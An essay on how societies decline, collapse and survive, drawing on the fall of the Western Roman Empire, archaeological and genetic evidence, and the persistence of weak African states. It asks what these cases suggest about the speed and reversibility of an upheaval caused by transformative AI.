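# How societies and economies decline, collapse and survive, and what that suggests about transformative AI

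## What it means for a society to decline, collapse or survive

Societal collapse is a large, lasting loss of a society's population, political organisation or economic complexity. Decline is a milder, sustained loss of power, output or capacity that leaves the basic order in place. Archaeologists and historians have long argued over why some societies collapse and others only decline, and people who worry about the future often draw on the same cases.

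In October 1777 a British army under General Burgoyne surrendered to the Americans at Saratoga. John Sinclair, a young Scottish landowner, brought Adam Smith the news and exclaimed that the nation was ruined. "There is a great deal of ruin in a nation," Smith replied. This version comes from *Various Correspondence in 1778*, a chapter of John Rae's life of Smith. *Adam Smith on the Mercantile System*, a University of Glasgow paper, says instead that Sinclair wrote to Smith, complaining that the nation must be ruined "if we go on at this rate". This second wording makes better sense of the reply. Sinclair expected ruin if the defeats continued, and Smith thought a country could lose a great deal before it was ruined. Britain went on to lose the thirteen colonies and survived.

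Seneca, the Roman philosopher and adviser to the emperor Nero, had taken the contrary view seventeen centuries earlier. He was writing after a fire, which The Spectator dates to AD 64, destroyed the city of Lugdunum, now Lyon. The news upset his friend Liberalis, who loved the city. Seneca wrote that it would be some consolation if things perished as slowly as they came into being, but growth is slow and ruin is rapid, and an hour is enough to overthrow an empire.

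Neither remark is very useful as evidence, because Smith was calming a young man down and Seneca was training his readers to expect misfortune. Smith was also responding to the loss of an army and Seneca to the burning of a city, and neither of those is the end of a society. The two remarks may not even contradict each other, because "ruin" can mean several different things.

### Two definitions of collapse

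In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". By "rapid" he means within a few decades. By "established" he means that the society had maintained its level of complexity, or had been growing towards it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore doesn't count the end of the Carolingian Empire as a collapse, because he regards it as a failed attempt to build an empire. In his account, a society is more complex when its people have more unequal access to resources and fill more kinds of social roles. A society that loses complexity has fewer specialised trades, weaker central control, less trade and less monumental building, and often a smaller territory under one ruler. The definition applies to societies of any size, so a chiefdom that breaks up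 into feuding villages has collapsed, just as Rome did. Tainter calls milder or slower losses weakness or decline.

Jared Diamond, whose *Collapse* brought the subject to a mass readership, defines collapse as a "drastic decrease" in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a wide area and "for an extended time". The archaeologist Guy Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, quotes him conceding that any cut-off between collapse and milder decline is arbitrary. Diamond excludes temporary losses, such as the American downturn of 2008 and the fall in Ireland's population during the famine of 1846–1851. The Irish example is a poor one, since emigration kept the population falling for generations afterwards. His definition also varies slightly, as he replaces complexity with standard of living in the OER Project's teaching video *Collapse*.

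The two definitions differ over population and speed. Tainter defines collapse as a political process that may or may not kill people, while Diamond counts a large enough loss of population as a collapse by itself. The Black Death, which killed perhaps half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, could count as a collapse under Diamond's definition but not under Tainter's because, as Middleton points out, the medieval states survived.

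The difference over speed has larger consequences. Diamond's "extended time" seems to describe how long the loss lasts, not how long it takes to arrive, so an empire that broke up over two centuries could count as a collapse. Tainter would call that a decline. His usage is reasonable, but anyone who studies only collapses in his sense will find that they were fast, because his definition excludes the slow ones. A definition meant for comparing speeds should therefore leave speed out, as "a large, lasting loss" does.

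Philosophers have raised a different objection. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) argues that losing complexity sometimes saves a society, and it takes its example from Tainter himself. He has written that the Byzantine Empire revived in the seventh century by slashing the size of its government while the economy re-formed around self-sufficient manors. That looks like a collapse by his definition, even though he describes it as saving the empire. Tainter could answer that Byzantium never dropped a full level of complexity. The paper replies that this misses the point, because collapse can't just mean simplification if simplifying can be a way to avoid collapse.

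In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo propose that a system collapses when it suffers a pervasive, hard-to-reverse loss of its basic functions. For a society, those include supplying people with food, security and shelter. This definition explains why collapse matters, which the usual definitions do not. They observe that the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a collapse by the usual definitions, yet most people would celebrate it. But a definition based on human welfare has to account for people who live in terrible conditions in societies that are not collapsing. Middleton, discussing an earlier definition based on "intolerable" conditions, mentions the slave miners of the Roman world and the child miners of nineteenth-century Britain, whose lives others might well find intolerable. Steel and colleagues address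 this by counting the needs of the majority, which means that a society can fail a large minority indefinitely without collapsing.

### Four things that can end

Some of this disagreement disappears once we specify what ended. Middleton complains that writers on collapse list empires, loose groups of city-states and tiny colonies together, as if the same thing had happened to each. To judge the speed and damage of a collapse, it helps to distinguish four things.

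A government is the people and offices that rule. It can fall overnight, as in a coup, without the rest of society collapsing. A state is the political unit itself, and state termination is the end of that unit, whatever happens to its people and economy. An economy is the production and exchange by which people get what they need, and it can fail while the government stays in power. A population shrinks when people die or leave.

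A population can shrink because people die or because they leave, and from a distance the two are easy to confuse. Detroit had nearly two million inhabitants in the 1950s, and Middleton cites a later count of about 714,000. Most of those it lost had moved away for work rather than died in a catastrophe. Middleton asks why anyone should expect past populations to have behaved differently. The same question arises about the Maya of Central America, whose classic period ended between about 900 and 1000 CE. Scholars dispute whether Maya society collapsed, though both sides agree that the class of divine kings was much diminished. One side cites the loss of population as evidence of collapse, while the other holds that only the warring kings fell and that the society adapted. Steel and colleagues think researchers can settle this by finding out where the people went. They would count widespread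 death from hunger, disease and war as collapse, and migration towards better prospects as adjustment.

A state can even try to outlast its land. In September 2023 Tuvalu, a Pacific island country, amended its constitution to declare that it would go on existing if climate change took its territory. At the other extreme, everything can go at once. On Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, the Taino population crashed to a tiny fraction of its size within a few decades of Columbus's arrival in 1492, and most of the Taino political organisation, culture and language went with it. (Middleton puts the starting figure at over three million; other estimates are far lower.)

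"Survival" needs the same care. People in Mesopotamia kept writing in cuneiform for three thousand years as states and empires rose and fell, possibly as late as the third century AD. Many archaeologists also think that collapse hit elites hardest, or at least most visibly, and that peasant farmers often felt it least. Farmers were still affected, because the breakup of a state tends to bring fighting, which reduces harvests and trade. Even so, a farmer and a courtier who lived through the same decade could reasonably have disagreed about whether their society had survived.

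### Three intervals

"Slow", like "ruin", is ambiguous. It can describe how long pressure builds before a breakdown, how long the breakdown takes, or how long recovery takes.

Imagine a kingdom in a dry valley that depends on one large canal. For eighty years its kings spend the money for dredging on palaces. Silt builds up, and the harvests shrink a little each decade. Then a flood breaks the main sluice. The harvest fails, the unpaid garrison goes home, and the king flees before the year is out. Farmers dig wells and within five years eat as well as they did before, but two centuries pass before anyone again collects taxes from the whole valley. The pressure built for eighty years, and the breakdown took less than one. Recovery took five years measured by food supply, but two hundred measured by the return of a valley-wide state. A courtier who dated the fall from the flood would agree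 with Seneca that ruin is rapid, while a clerk who had watched the kingdom absorb eighty years of neglect might prefer Smith's view that a nation can withstand a great deal of ruin.

The flood in this story is a shock, meaning an event that is fast compared with the time a society needs to respond. Whether a shock is fatal depends partly on what came before it. In Tainter's theory, societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, public works and rules, all of which take resources to maintain. As these accumulate, each addition brings less benefit and takes more resources, until the society has little in reserve and its members get little in return for what they contribute. If he is right, a long build-up and a sudden collapse are parts of one process. Middleton objects that the theory still needs a trigger, because it does not explain which problem made a particular society collapse,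 or when.

Real cases show the same mixture of slow and sudden decline. The Western Chou (or Zhou) kings of early China were losing power as early as 934 BC, on the dates Tainter gives. Their rule ended about 160 years later, in 771 BC, when northern invaders sacked their capital and the last Western Chou king died in battle. The dynasty moved east, where its kings reigned as figureheads until 256 BC, and nobody reunified China until 221 BC, some 550 years after the sack. War was almost continuous in those centuries, but it was also then that Confucius lived and Chinese political thought took its classical form.

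Egypt recovered sooner. Its Old Kingdom, the centralised monarchy of the early pharaohs, collapsed in 2181 BC, and a new dynasty began to restore unity fifty years later, in 2131 BC. The recovery took much longer if it is measured by full central control, because the kings did not fully suppress local independence until about 1870 BC.

### Traces, comparisons and the question about AI

Most of these societies left no statistics, so researchers rely on proxies, which are measurable traces of things nobody recorded. Tree rings, for example, can be a proxy for past climate. Middleton describes a study of the Maya in which two oceanographers used the chemistry of lake-bed cores and stalactites from the northern Yucatán to infer a moderate drop in rainfall. From that they inferred smaller harvests, then a catastrophic fall in population, and then social disruption. The chemistry is evidence about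 rainfall, and each later step is a further inference, but the radio news presented the whole chain as the solution to a mystery.

Two proxies for the same loss can also show declines of different sizes. In southern Mesopotamia, the number of settlements fell by 40 per cent in roughly the thousand years after the Third Dynasty of Ur fell in about 2000 BC, while the settled area shrank by 77 per cent. The remaining settlements must have been much smaller on average, so counting settlements alone would miss about half of the decline in settled area.

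Another difficulty is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new one. Writers on collapse choose very different sets. Tainter's main examples are the Western Roman Empire, the classic Maya and the Ancestral Puebloans of the American Southwest. Diamond also uses the Maya and the Puebloans, but adds Easter Island and the Norse colonies in Greenland. An empire and a small outpost at the edge of the habitable world are weak evidence about each other. A worse problem is that a list of only collapses leaves out every society that survived similar strain, so it can help show how collapses unfold but not how often they happen.

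These difficulties also arise with transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition sets a minimum size for the change, but not how fast it happens or whether it leaves people better off.

A transformation on that scale could be an upheaval without being a collapse. Middleton objects to definitions of collapse so broad that they might include the Christianisation of Rome or votes for women in Britain. The question is whether we can learn from past cases how fast, deep and reversible an AI upheaval would be. Speed might refer to the build-up or to the break. Depth depends on whether a government, a state or an economy falls, or whether people die in large numbers. Reversibility concerns the recovery, which in ancient China took five and a half centuries. No society has yet been through an AI upheaval, so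 there is no ready-made reference class. Past cases can help only to the extent that whatever set their pace, whether armies, harvests or the loyalty of officials, would still set the pace in an economy remade by AI.

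## The end of the Western Roman Empire

In 476 the general Odoacer deposed the young emperor Romulus Augustulus in Italy and did not replace him. That ended the western half of the Roman Empire as a state. The eastern half, with its capital at Constantinople, lasted until the Ottomans took the city in 1453. Historians largely agree on the political events but disagree about how much else ended in the West, how quickly, and whether the western economy had been failing long before the government did.

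### From the third-century crisis to 476

The empire had come close to breaking up two centuries earlier. From the 230s the Sassanian dynasty turned what are now Iraq and Iran into a rival superpower, whose armies defeated three Roman emperors and captured the last of them, Valerian. In History News Network's *Why Did Rome Fall?*, the historian Peter Heather estimates that Rome needed fifty years of military and fiscal adjustment to raise enough forces to hold the Sassanians back. To pay its growing army, the government minted more coins than its stock of silver could support, and prices soared. Rome had countered the Sassanian threat by the end of the third century, and the empire stayed largely intact for most of the fourth.

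Between the first and fourth centuries, the many small Germanic groups beyond Rome's Rhine and Danube frontier gave way to a few large ones, such as the Franks and the Goths, with more productive farms, richer leaders and more warriors. Heather thinks trade and political contact with Rome did much to cause this. From about 370, the Huns, nomads who had suddenly become powerful on Europe's eastern edge, drove some of these peoples towards the frontier.

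In 376 a large body of Goths crossed the Danube, and two years later they killed the emperor Valens and destroyed much of his army at Adrianople. A second wave of peoples entered the empire between 405 and 408, and Roman rule in Britain ended in about 410. The Vandals, who had come with the second wave, moved through Gaul and Spain to North Africa. In 439 they captured Carthage, and the western government lost the taxes from its richest remaining provinces. Constantinople sent a large fleet to recover Africa in 468, but the Vandals burned much of the fleet. By 476 Italy no longer had an emperor.

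### How lost provinces cost Rome its army

The army depended on taxes, most of which came from farmland, and the farmland needed the army's protection. In Heather's account, the immigrant groups first destroyed Roman armies and then ravaged or seized the land whose taxes would have paid for new ones. With fewer soldiers, the government couldn't stop the Anglo-Saxons and Franks from taking Britain and north-eastern Gaul, which cut its revenue further. Local landowners couldn't move their estates, so once an immigrant group dominated their district, they had to come to terms with it or risk losing their wealth. When they came to terms, the emperor lost their taxes and their political support.

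A made-up example shows how fast such a loop can run. Suppose an emperor has ten provinces, each paying 10 units of tax a year. The court and its officials cost 40 units however many provinces he rules. The remaining 60 pays for soldiers, which is just enough to hold all ten provinces at 6 units each. Invaders then seize two provinces. Revenue falls to 80 and the money for soldiers to 40, enough to hold six of the remaining eight. With six provinces he collects 60 and has 20 for soldiers, enough to hold three. With three he collects 30, which doesn't cover the court, so he has nothing left for soldiers and loses those provinces too.

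Suppose instead that holding a province takes only 4 units. After the same invasion he needs 32 units for soldiers and still has 40, so the losses stop and he has 8 units left for a counter-attack. Whether one loss leads to more depends on how much slack the state had beforehand.

Heather argues that the empire had plenty of slack before the rise of Persia and much less afterwards. Economic growth could not solve its problems after 400, because farm output had already peaked and the government had no way to increase it. He also believes that Rome could have dealt with each group of immigrants if they had arrived separately, and that they would have done so without the Huns. Real emperors also had options that the imaginary one lacks, such as cutting other spending or hiring one group of barbarians to fight another. That may be why the western state survived for 37 years after it lost Carthage.

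Heather calls the immigrants the "prime mover" of the collapse, because Rome had lived with its internal limits for five hundred years. This argument is inconclusive, because a weakness can be harmless for centuries and still explain why a particular blow was fatal. The eastern empire is stronger evidence for his view. It had the same institutions and lasted for centuries more, so those institutions were not enough on their own to doom a state. But geography also helped the East, because the sea and Constantinople's walls protected its richest provinces, in Egypt, Syria and Asia Minor, from the peoples who crossed the Danube.

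### Was the economy already failing?

In the mid-twentieth century, many historians thought that the western economy had collapsed first and caused the state to collapse. They relied on written references to inflation in the third century and to trouble collecting taxes in the fourth. In the 1970s archaeologists began to test this by walking over ploughed fields and collecting every piece of pottery the plough had brought up. Dense scatters of pottery indicate a buried settlement, and specialists can date many Roman pots to within ten or twenty years. The archaeologists could therefore estimate how many settlements a region had and when people lived in them.

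The archaeologists were surprised to find that farming activity peaked in the fourth century across the vast majority of the empire. Heather concludes that total output was higher in the late empire than ever before, and that economic crisis therefore can't explain the political collapse of the fifth century. Inferring output from settlements requires some caution, since a count of farms doesn't measure how much each produced or how much its tenants kept. Still, so many working farms are hard to reconcile with the old view that the countryside was exhausted.

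Lead in Greenland's ice seems at first to contradict him. The Romans extracted much of their silver from lead ores. Smelting these ores released lead into the air, and some of it drifted north and fell with the snow, so lead in old ice is a proxy for silver production. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) measured this lead in a long ice core, with about twelve readings for each year of the Roman period and layers dated to within a year or two. Historians had previously argued about Roman growth using just 18 samples spread over nineteen centuries.

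In the new record, emissions under the early emperors were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, reached the empire in 165. They were lowest during the third-century crisis, which included another severe epidemic, and their first major recovery came only in about 750. McConnell and colleagues suggest that the plague killed miners, drove others away and reduced demand by shrinking the population. They conclude that the plague ended two centuries of economic growth.

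The plunge is securely dated, but that conclusion is uncertain. Lead emissions track silver production, and in the late third century the Roman state moved to a currency based on gold and copper. It then needed less new silver, regardless of how its farms were doing. The record is also much more sensitive to emissions from some places than from others. To convert lead in the ice into emissions in Europe, the team used a model of how twentieth-century winds would have carried the particles. In that model, a ton of lead released in the southern or eastern Mediterranean leaves about a seventh as much in the Greenland ice as a ton released in southern Spain, while a ton released in Britain leaves about four times as much. An increase in mining in Britain could therefore hide a larger fall in Spain. The total quantities could be wrong by a factor of two, but such an error would not remove the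 drop after 165.

So Heather and McConnell can both be right. Western silver mining collapsed three hundred years before the western state did, and farming in most of the empire peaked in between. The plague may have weakened Rome, but the long gap makes it unlikely that the mines' decline brought down the state.

### Abrupt end or slow transformation?

Since the 1970s many historians have avoided the word "fall". The most influential is Peter Brown, whose *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) treated the centuries from AD 150 to 750 as a distinct and creative age. His successors usually wrote of "transformation" instead. In *Gibbon Was Right*, Jongman (2007) credits Brown above all with revealing the vitality and originality of late antique culture, and with teaching historians to distrust the traditional dates. Jongman admires the work but thinks that the Roman economy did decline and fall.

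The historian and archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins is the best-known critic of the transformation school. In *The End of The Roman Empire*, he describes two new orthodoxies. One holds that the empire peacefully accommodated the barbarians as its defenders, and the other that Roman culture quietly turned into something else. He argues that neither fits the archaeological evidence.

Much of Ward-Perkins's evidence is pottery. *The Disappearance of Comfort*, an Oxford University Press excerpt from his book *The Fall of Rome*, describes an Italian peasant of the Roman period who might eat off tableware from the Naples area, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. Roman potters made good, standardised wares in enormous numbers, and traders carried them hundreds of miles to poor households as well as rich ones. Ward-Perkins thinks the West did not again have pottery that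 was as good, plentiful and widely distributed until perhaps the fourteenth century.

Historians didn't always believe in such a trading economy. ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), an essay by the historian Bret Devereaux, describes how archaeologists refuted Moses Finley's *The Ancient Economy* (1973) with a large amount of data. The attitudes of aristocrats who mostly hated merchants proved a poor guide to what merchants did.

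The losses were worst in Britain. In the early fifth century British potters stopped using the wheel, and nobody reintroduced it for almost 300 years. People also stopped building in mortared stone and brick. Ward-Perkins, in *A Return to Prehistory?*, admits that a change of taste might explain the buildings, but no one had a cultural reason to give up the wheel, which is just a quick way to make thin-walled pots. He infers that too few customers were left to support a specialist potter, though he concedes that this is hard to believe. He also notes that before the Roman conquest of AD 43, southern Britain had silver coins, imported wine and pottery industries that served whole regions, a level it did not reach again until about 700.

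Ward-Perkins's strongest piece of evidence may be a pottery bottle from Sutton Hoo, where an East Anglian ruler was buried in the early seventh century with gold jewellery and silver from the eastern Mediterranean. The bottle was made on a wheel, so it was probably a prized import. Two or three centuries earlier, a peasant could have owned one like it. Luxury goods still crossed Europe, but cheap, well-made goods had disappeared from Britain.

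Pottery survives when cloth, leather, timber and most food do not, so a historian who relies on it will notice the loss of mass-produced goods more easily than the survival of anything else. Britain was also an extreme case. Ward-Perkins accepts that some trade, coinage and regional industry continued around the western Mediterranean, although he thinks the fall there may have been just as great, because the economy started from a much higher level. For Gaul, Quade and Gowland's *Modelling Health during Societal Collapse* summarises excavations that indicate a sharp break north of the Loire and a more gradual change to the south, where some towns kept their importance and trade continued on a smaller scale.

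Brown and Ward-Perkins were mostly studying different things. Religion, learning and law could flourish in a region where people could no longer buy good pottery. Their accounts do conflict if "transformation" means that the change was painless, because ordinary people lost goods they had used every day. On that point Ward-Perkins is more convincing, at least for Britain and northern Gaul.

### A core from Yorkshire

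Even in Britain not every industry failed at once. For *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (2025), Loveluck, Millett and colleagues took a core almost six metres long from an old channel of the River Ure, 500 metres from a Roman town where smiths had worked iron on a large scale. Silt had built up there slowly for centuries, and metal from nearby smelting and smithing settled on it. The team measured 56 elements and separated pollution from natural dust by comparing the metals with titanium, which comes from the dust.

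Loveluck and colleagues found that ironworking declined only slightly after Roman rule ended and then grew until the middle of the sixth century. Lead production was already low before the Romans left, and it also rose a little afterwards. Pollution from iron, lead, copper and zinc then fell steeply in the second half of the sixth century and began to recover in the early seventh. They are unsure why it fell, but point out that bubonic plague had reached eastern England by then and that repeated epidemics struck north-western Europe between the 540s and the 590s.

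*Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025), a news item from Antiquity, the journal that published the study, makes the bolder claim that the findings prove there was no total economic collapse. A single core can't prove that for a whole country. Loveluck and colleagues write of "islands" of surviving metal-producing communities, so the economy could have collapsed elsewhere. The core's dates are also rough for these centuries. After 1100 its ups and downs agree well with written records of lead production, war and plague, which is good evidence that the method works. Before then the dating error is so wide that the researchers trust only trends lasting several decades, so the crash could have begun somewhat before or after 550.

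The core doesn't refute Ward-Perkins either. A smith can live by making and mending tools for nearby farmers, while a specialist potter needs thousands of customers and safe roads to reach them. Smiths could probably keep working in a poorer, more local economy that couldn't support specialist potters.

### Who lived on the old frontier

The population of the frontier also changed. In *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce*, Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues (2026) sequenced 258 ancient genomes, most of them from early medieval cemeteries in southern Germany. Their main site was the Bavarian village of Altheim. They used radiocarbon dates, grave goods, age at death and family relationships to estimate when each person was born and died.

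The people buried in Altheim's cemetery before about 470 were of northern European descent and married mostly among themselves. Their families had probably lived in or near Roman territory for generations, perhaps as soldiers or as farm workers whom the Roman authorities had settled there. Graves from after about 470 also contain people with ancestry typical of Roman towns and forts, much of it from Italy and the Balkans. The two groups intermarried immediately, and the archaeologists found no consistent difference between their graves. By the early seventh century, their descendants genetically resembled modern central Europeans.

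Most of the newcomers to Altheim were provincial Romans, not the invading barbarians of the traditional story, and few had come far. Traces of strontium in the body reflect where someone grew up, and suggest that about 35 per cent of the villagers alive in about 470 came from elsewhere, but only 7 per cent by 540. Blöcher and colleagues suggest that when Roman authority collapsed, peasants legally tied to their landlords' estates became free to move to nearby villages. The genomes are consistent with this, but we can't tell from them why anyone moved.

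Accounts of the study differ over how sudden the change was. University of Fribourg's *Ancient genome identify the Early Middle Ages as a melting pot* (2026) describes a gradual transformation by small groups over a long period. Dunham reported for Reuters that Joachim Burger, the senior author, called the match in time between the fall of the western empire and the genetic shift "remarkably precise". Both descriptions are fair, since the influx began within about a generation of 476 and the mixing took five or six generations. But "precise" is a little strong, because the estimated range of birth dates spans nearly forty years or more for half of the people in the study, and fewer than 20 identified people were alive at Altheim at any one time before 470.

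Burger also said in Scientific American's *What happened after the fall of Rome?* that the findings were "more a story of peaceful integration". They do show that families of different origins had children together, but genomes can't show whether farms were raided or burned. The study itself raises the possibility that fighting in the region displaced peasants. Other cemeteries in southern Germany have a similar mixture of ancestries, but their samples are smaller. At one of them, Burgweinting, four women of almost purely northern descent were buried with lavish goods, while a neighbouring group of mixed ancestry had modest graves.

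The family trees are the best evidence for the transformation school. Most couples seem to have been monogamous for life. They avoided marrying relatives, and family lines sometimes continued through daughters. These practices fit late Roman law and Christian teaching. The villagers kept Roman family customs after the Roman state was gone, though people elsewhere may not have. The geneticist Toomas Kivisild, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that people in post-Roman English cemeteries were much less closely related.

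These findings are compatible because the people they describe depended on Rome in different ways. Spanish silver miners worked largely to supply the mint. British potters needed a mass market, and they had none without the army, the towns and the roads. Yorkshire smiths could find the ore, fuel and farmers they needed nearby. Couples in Bavaria could marry and raise children with or without an emperor in Italy.

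### Did people become taller and healthier?

Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at the University of Cambridge, thinks the end of an empire was often good for its subjects. "After the fall of Rome, people actually got taller and healthier," he told an interviewer in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, because collapse often freed people from domination and taxation and let them return to farming. In his essay *The rewards of ruin*, he explains that he trusts skeletons over chronicles because elites wrote the laments for fallen cities, while bones and teeth preserve evidence of how everyone else lived. Taller people usually ate better and suffered less from disease as children.

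Good evidence supports the first half of his claim. *Multidimensional Patterns of European Health, Work, and Violence* (Baten, Steckel and colleagues, 2019) draws on a large joint study of skeletons from the past two millennia and finds that health was "surprisingly good" in the early medieval period. A chart in *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, a blog post by Book and Sword, shows the heights of men and women in the western provinces at their lowest from about 150 BC to AD 400 and rising steeply after that. Quade and Gowland tested whether the end of Roman rule in Gaul had stunted growth, as the collapse of the Soviet Union did. They measured thigh bones from 269 skeletons and found more signs of stress in the Roman period than afterwards.

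However, only 47 of those skeletons date from the Roman period, and all of them come from two sites in the south. Quade and Gowland therefore could not compare the later northern skeletons with Roman-period ones from the north, where excavators see the sharper break. Their results are a reasonable argument against a health catastrophe in southern Gaul, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the West.

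The timing is a bigger problem for Kemp's explanation. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman et al., 2019) uses about 10,000 skeletons from all periods and regions of Roman history. The bones indicate that living conditions worsened in the last two centuries BC and began to improve in the second century AD, some three hundred years before the Western Empire fell. Conditions moved in the opposite direction to population. Plague could produce that pattern even while the empire was still collecting taxes, because the survivors had more land each and lived in less crowded conditions. The blog's chart shows the improvement starting only after 400, so the two sources disagree about the timing, which would decide the matter. The 2019 study deserves more weight because it is larger and better documented, but it doesn't settle the question for every province.

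England doesn't fit Kemp's account easily either. The average height of men there rose from 167 to 170 centimetres under Roman rule, according to the University of Oxford's *Highs and lows of an Englishman's average height over 2000 years* (2017).

Migration could also make skeletal height a misleading measure of nutrition. If people of northern European descent were taller on average for genetic reasons and more of them settled in a province, its cemeteries would contain taller skeletons even if diets had not improved. Childhood deaths can also distort the averages, because sickly children who survive may become short adults, while those who die are not counted in the adult figures.

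Health is only part of welfare. The Scholar's Stage, another history blog, includes the end of Rome among several cases in which health and wealth moved in different directions. A family in fifth-century Britain may have had more meat and milk than its grandparents but lost their tiled roof, good crockery and coins. Kemp is probably right that many people in the former western provinces were taller than their Roman ancestors, but the evidence that Rome's fall made them taller is weak.

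### How long each part took to fail

How long the western state took to fall depends on where one starts counting. It fell a hundred years after the Goths crossed the Danube, about seventy years after the second wave of invasions, and 37 years after the loss of Carthage. Other parts of Roman life changed over different timescales. The dates in the table are approximate, especially for pottery and Aldborough.

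| What failed | When it failed | How long the failure took | When it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western silver mining | From 165 | A few years for the first plunge | About 750 |
| The western state | 376–476 | A century, or 37 years from the loss of Carthage | It did not |
| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | Early fifth century | Probably a few decades | About 700 |
| Everyday comfort across the West | Fifth to seventh centuries | Two centuries or more | Perhaps the fourteenth century, judging by pottery |
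| Metalworking at Aldborough | About 550–600 | Up to fifty years | From the early seventh century |

By Tainter's limit of a few decades, the losses of British pottery and silver mining count as rapid. The fall of the western state counts only if measured from a late starting date, and living standards across the whole West fell too slowly to count. Pottery making in Britain could have disappeared within the lifetime of someone apprenticed in 400, whereas a smith at Aldborough could have trained his son and grandson before metalworking there began to decline.

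## Fragile states that persist

The western Roman emperors lost provinces, then the taxes that paid for their soldiers, and finally the state. Since the 1960s, several African governments have also lost control of large parts of their territory, but their states have survived. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (1982), the political scientists Jackson and Rosberg asked why.

The governments they described were very weak. Soldiers carried out more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 1958 and the summer of 1981. In 1981 the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda could not claim a monopoly of force in their own countries. By one estimate, the governing elite in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, took as much as 60 per cent of the national budget. When rebels based in Angola invaded Zaire's copper-mining province in 1977 and 1978, the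 army couldn't stop them, and President Mobutu had to call on Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States. Yet no state in the region had broken up, or lost territory to a neighbour, against its government's will.

### Control and recognition

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly of force over a territory. By that test, some African countries stopped being states for years at a time, but other countries went on treating them as states. Jackson and Rosberg therefore distinguish empirical statehood, which is a government's control of a territory and its population, from juridical statehood, which is recognition by other states whether or not the government has that control.

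Jackson and Rosberg compare two small territories in southern Africa. Transkei was one of the "homelands" that South Africa's apartheid government set up for black people. It was as much a state in practice as some other African territories, but only South Africa recognised it. Lesotho, which lies entirely within South Africa, became independent from Britain, and other states recognised it. Jackson and Rosberg predicted that Transkei would probably last only as long as apartheid did, and they were right. The table also includes Somaliland, a region of northern Somalia that declared independence in 1991.

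| Political unit | Did it control its territory? | Did other states recognise it? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya in the 1970s | Mostly | Yes | It still exists |
| Chad in 1981 | No | Yes | It still exists |
| Transkei | About as well as some recognised states | Only South Africa did | South Africa reabsorbed it in 1994 |
| Somaliland | Mostly | No UN member did for over thirty years | It still governs itself |

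African governments upheld the borders that European colonisers had drawn, partly for ideological reasons. Nationalists had won independence colony by colony, so even the most arbitrary colony came to stand for liberation. Governments also acted out of self-interest, because most ruled over ethnic groups that might want to secede and feared that a neighbour would help them do it. In 1963 they formed the Organization of African Unity, whose members promised to respect one another's sovereignty. At its founding meeting, the Kenyan delegates answered Somali claims on Kenyan territory by saying that Somalis who disliked living in Kenya were free to leave.

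Outsiders supported the same rule. The United Nations and other international organisations admitted even tiny former colonies as equals, and foreign powers mostly intervened only when a government invited them. In 1977 Somalia invaded Ethiopia to seize the Ogaden, a region where many Somalis lived. The Soviet Union, which had been arming Somalia, switched sides. Ethiopian troops drove the Somali army out with Soviet and Cuban help, but did not then invade Somalia.

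Jackson and Rosberg use Tanzania's 1979 invasion of Uganda to argue that military weakness alone does not explain why African states did not conquer their neighbours. Tanzania's army was strong enough to overthrow Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, but Tanzania did not annex the country, and Uganda survived as a state.

Their argument has held up fairly well since 1982. Eritrea left Ethiopia in 1993 and South Sudan left Sudan in 2011, both with the consent of the government they were leaving. But those governments consented only after decades of war, so force did help to change the borders.

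### When weak states died

In early modern Europe, rulers usually had to control a territory before others would recognise their right to it. They built up their states over centuries by defeating rivals at home and competing with rivals abroad, and those who couldn't raise enough taxes and soldiers risked losing their territory. Poland, for example, had a small army and a parliament in which any single member could block legislation, and it lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. These three powers divided it among themselves in stages, and by 1795 no Polish state was left. In Jackson and Rosberg's account, modern African states were instead recognised before they had effective control of their territory, and they may never gain it.

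The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied two centuries of such cases in *State Death*. Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 are gone, but very few have disappeared since 1945. As a rough estimate, if half of the 1816 states had disappeared by 1945, their average hazard rate (the chance that a surviving state disappears in the next year) was about one in two hundred, which gives a state roughly a 40 per cent chance of disappearing within a century. Not all of these states were conquered, since some small ones merged into larger states such as Germany and Italy.

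Most state deaths since 1945 have been peaceful. Voluntary mergers, as in Germany and Yemen, and voluntary break-ups, as in Czechoslovakia, have far outnumbered violent deaths, according to a passage from Fazal's book that the blog post *what's the difference?* (2022) reproduces from a Vox article. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is probably an exception.

Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die, because each rival had a reason to seize the buffer before the other did. She argues that after 1945 the United States largely stopped such seizures by promoting and enforcing a norm against conquest. The timing fits, but other things also changed in 1945, including the arrival of nuclear weapons, which made war between great powers far more dangerous.

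The norm against conquest has also protected states' survival better than their territory. Altman (2020), in *Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945*, finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than scholars had thought. Before 1945, governments often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war over it.

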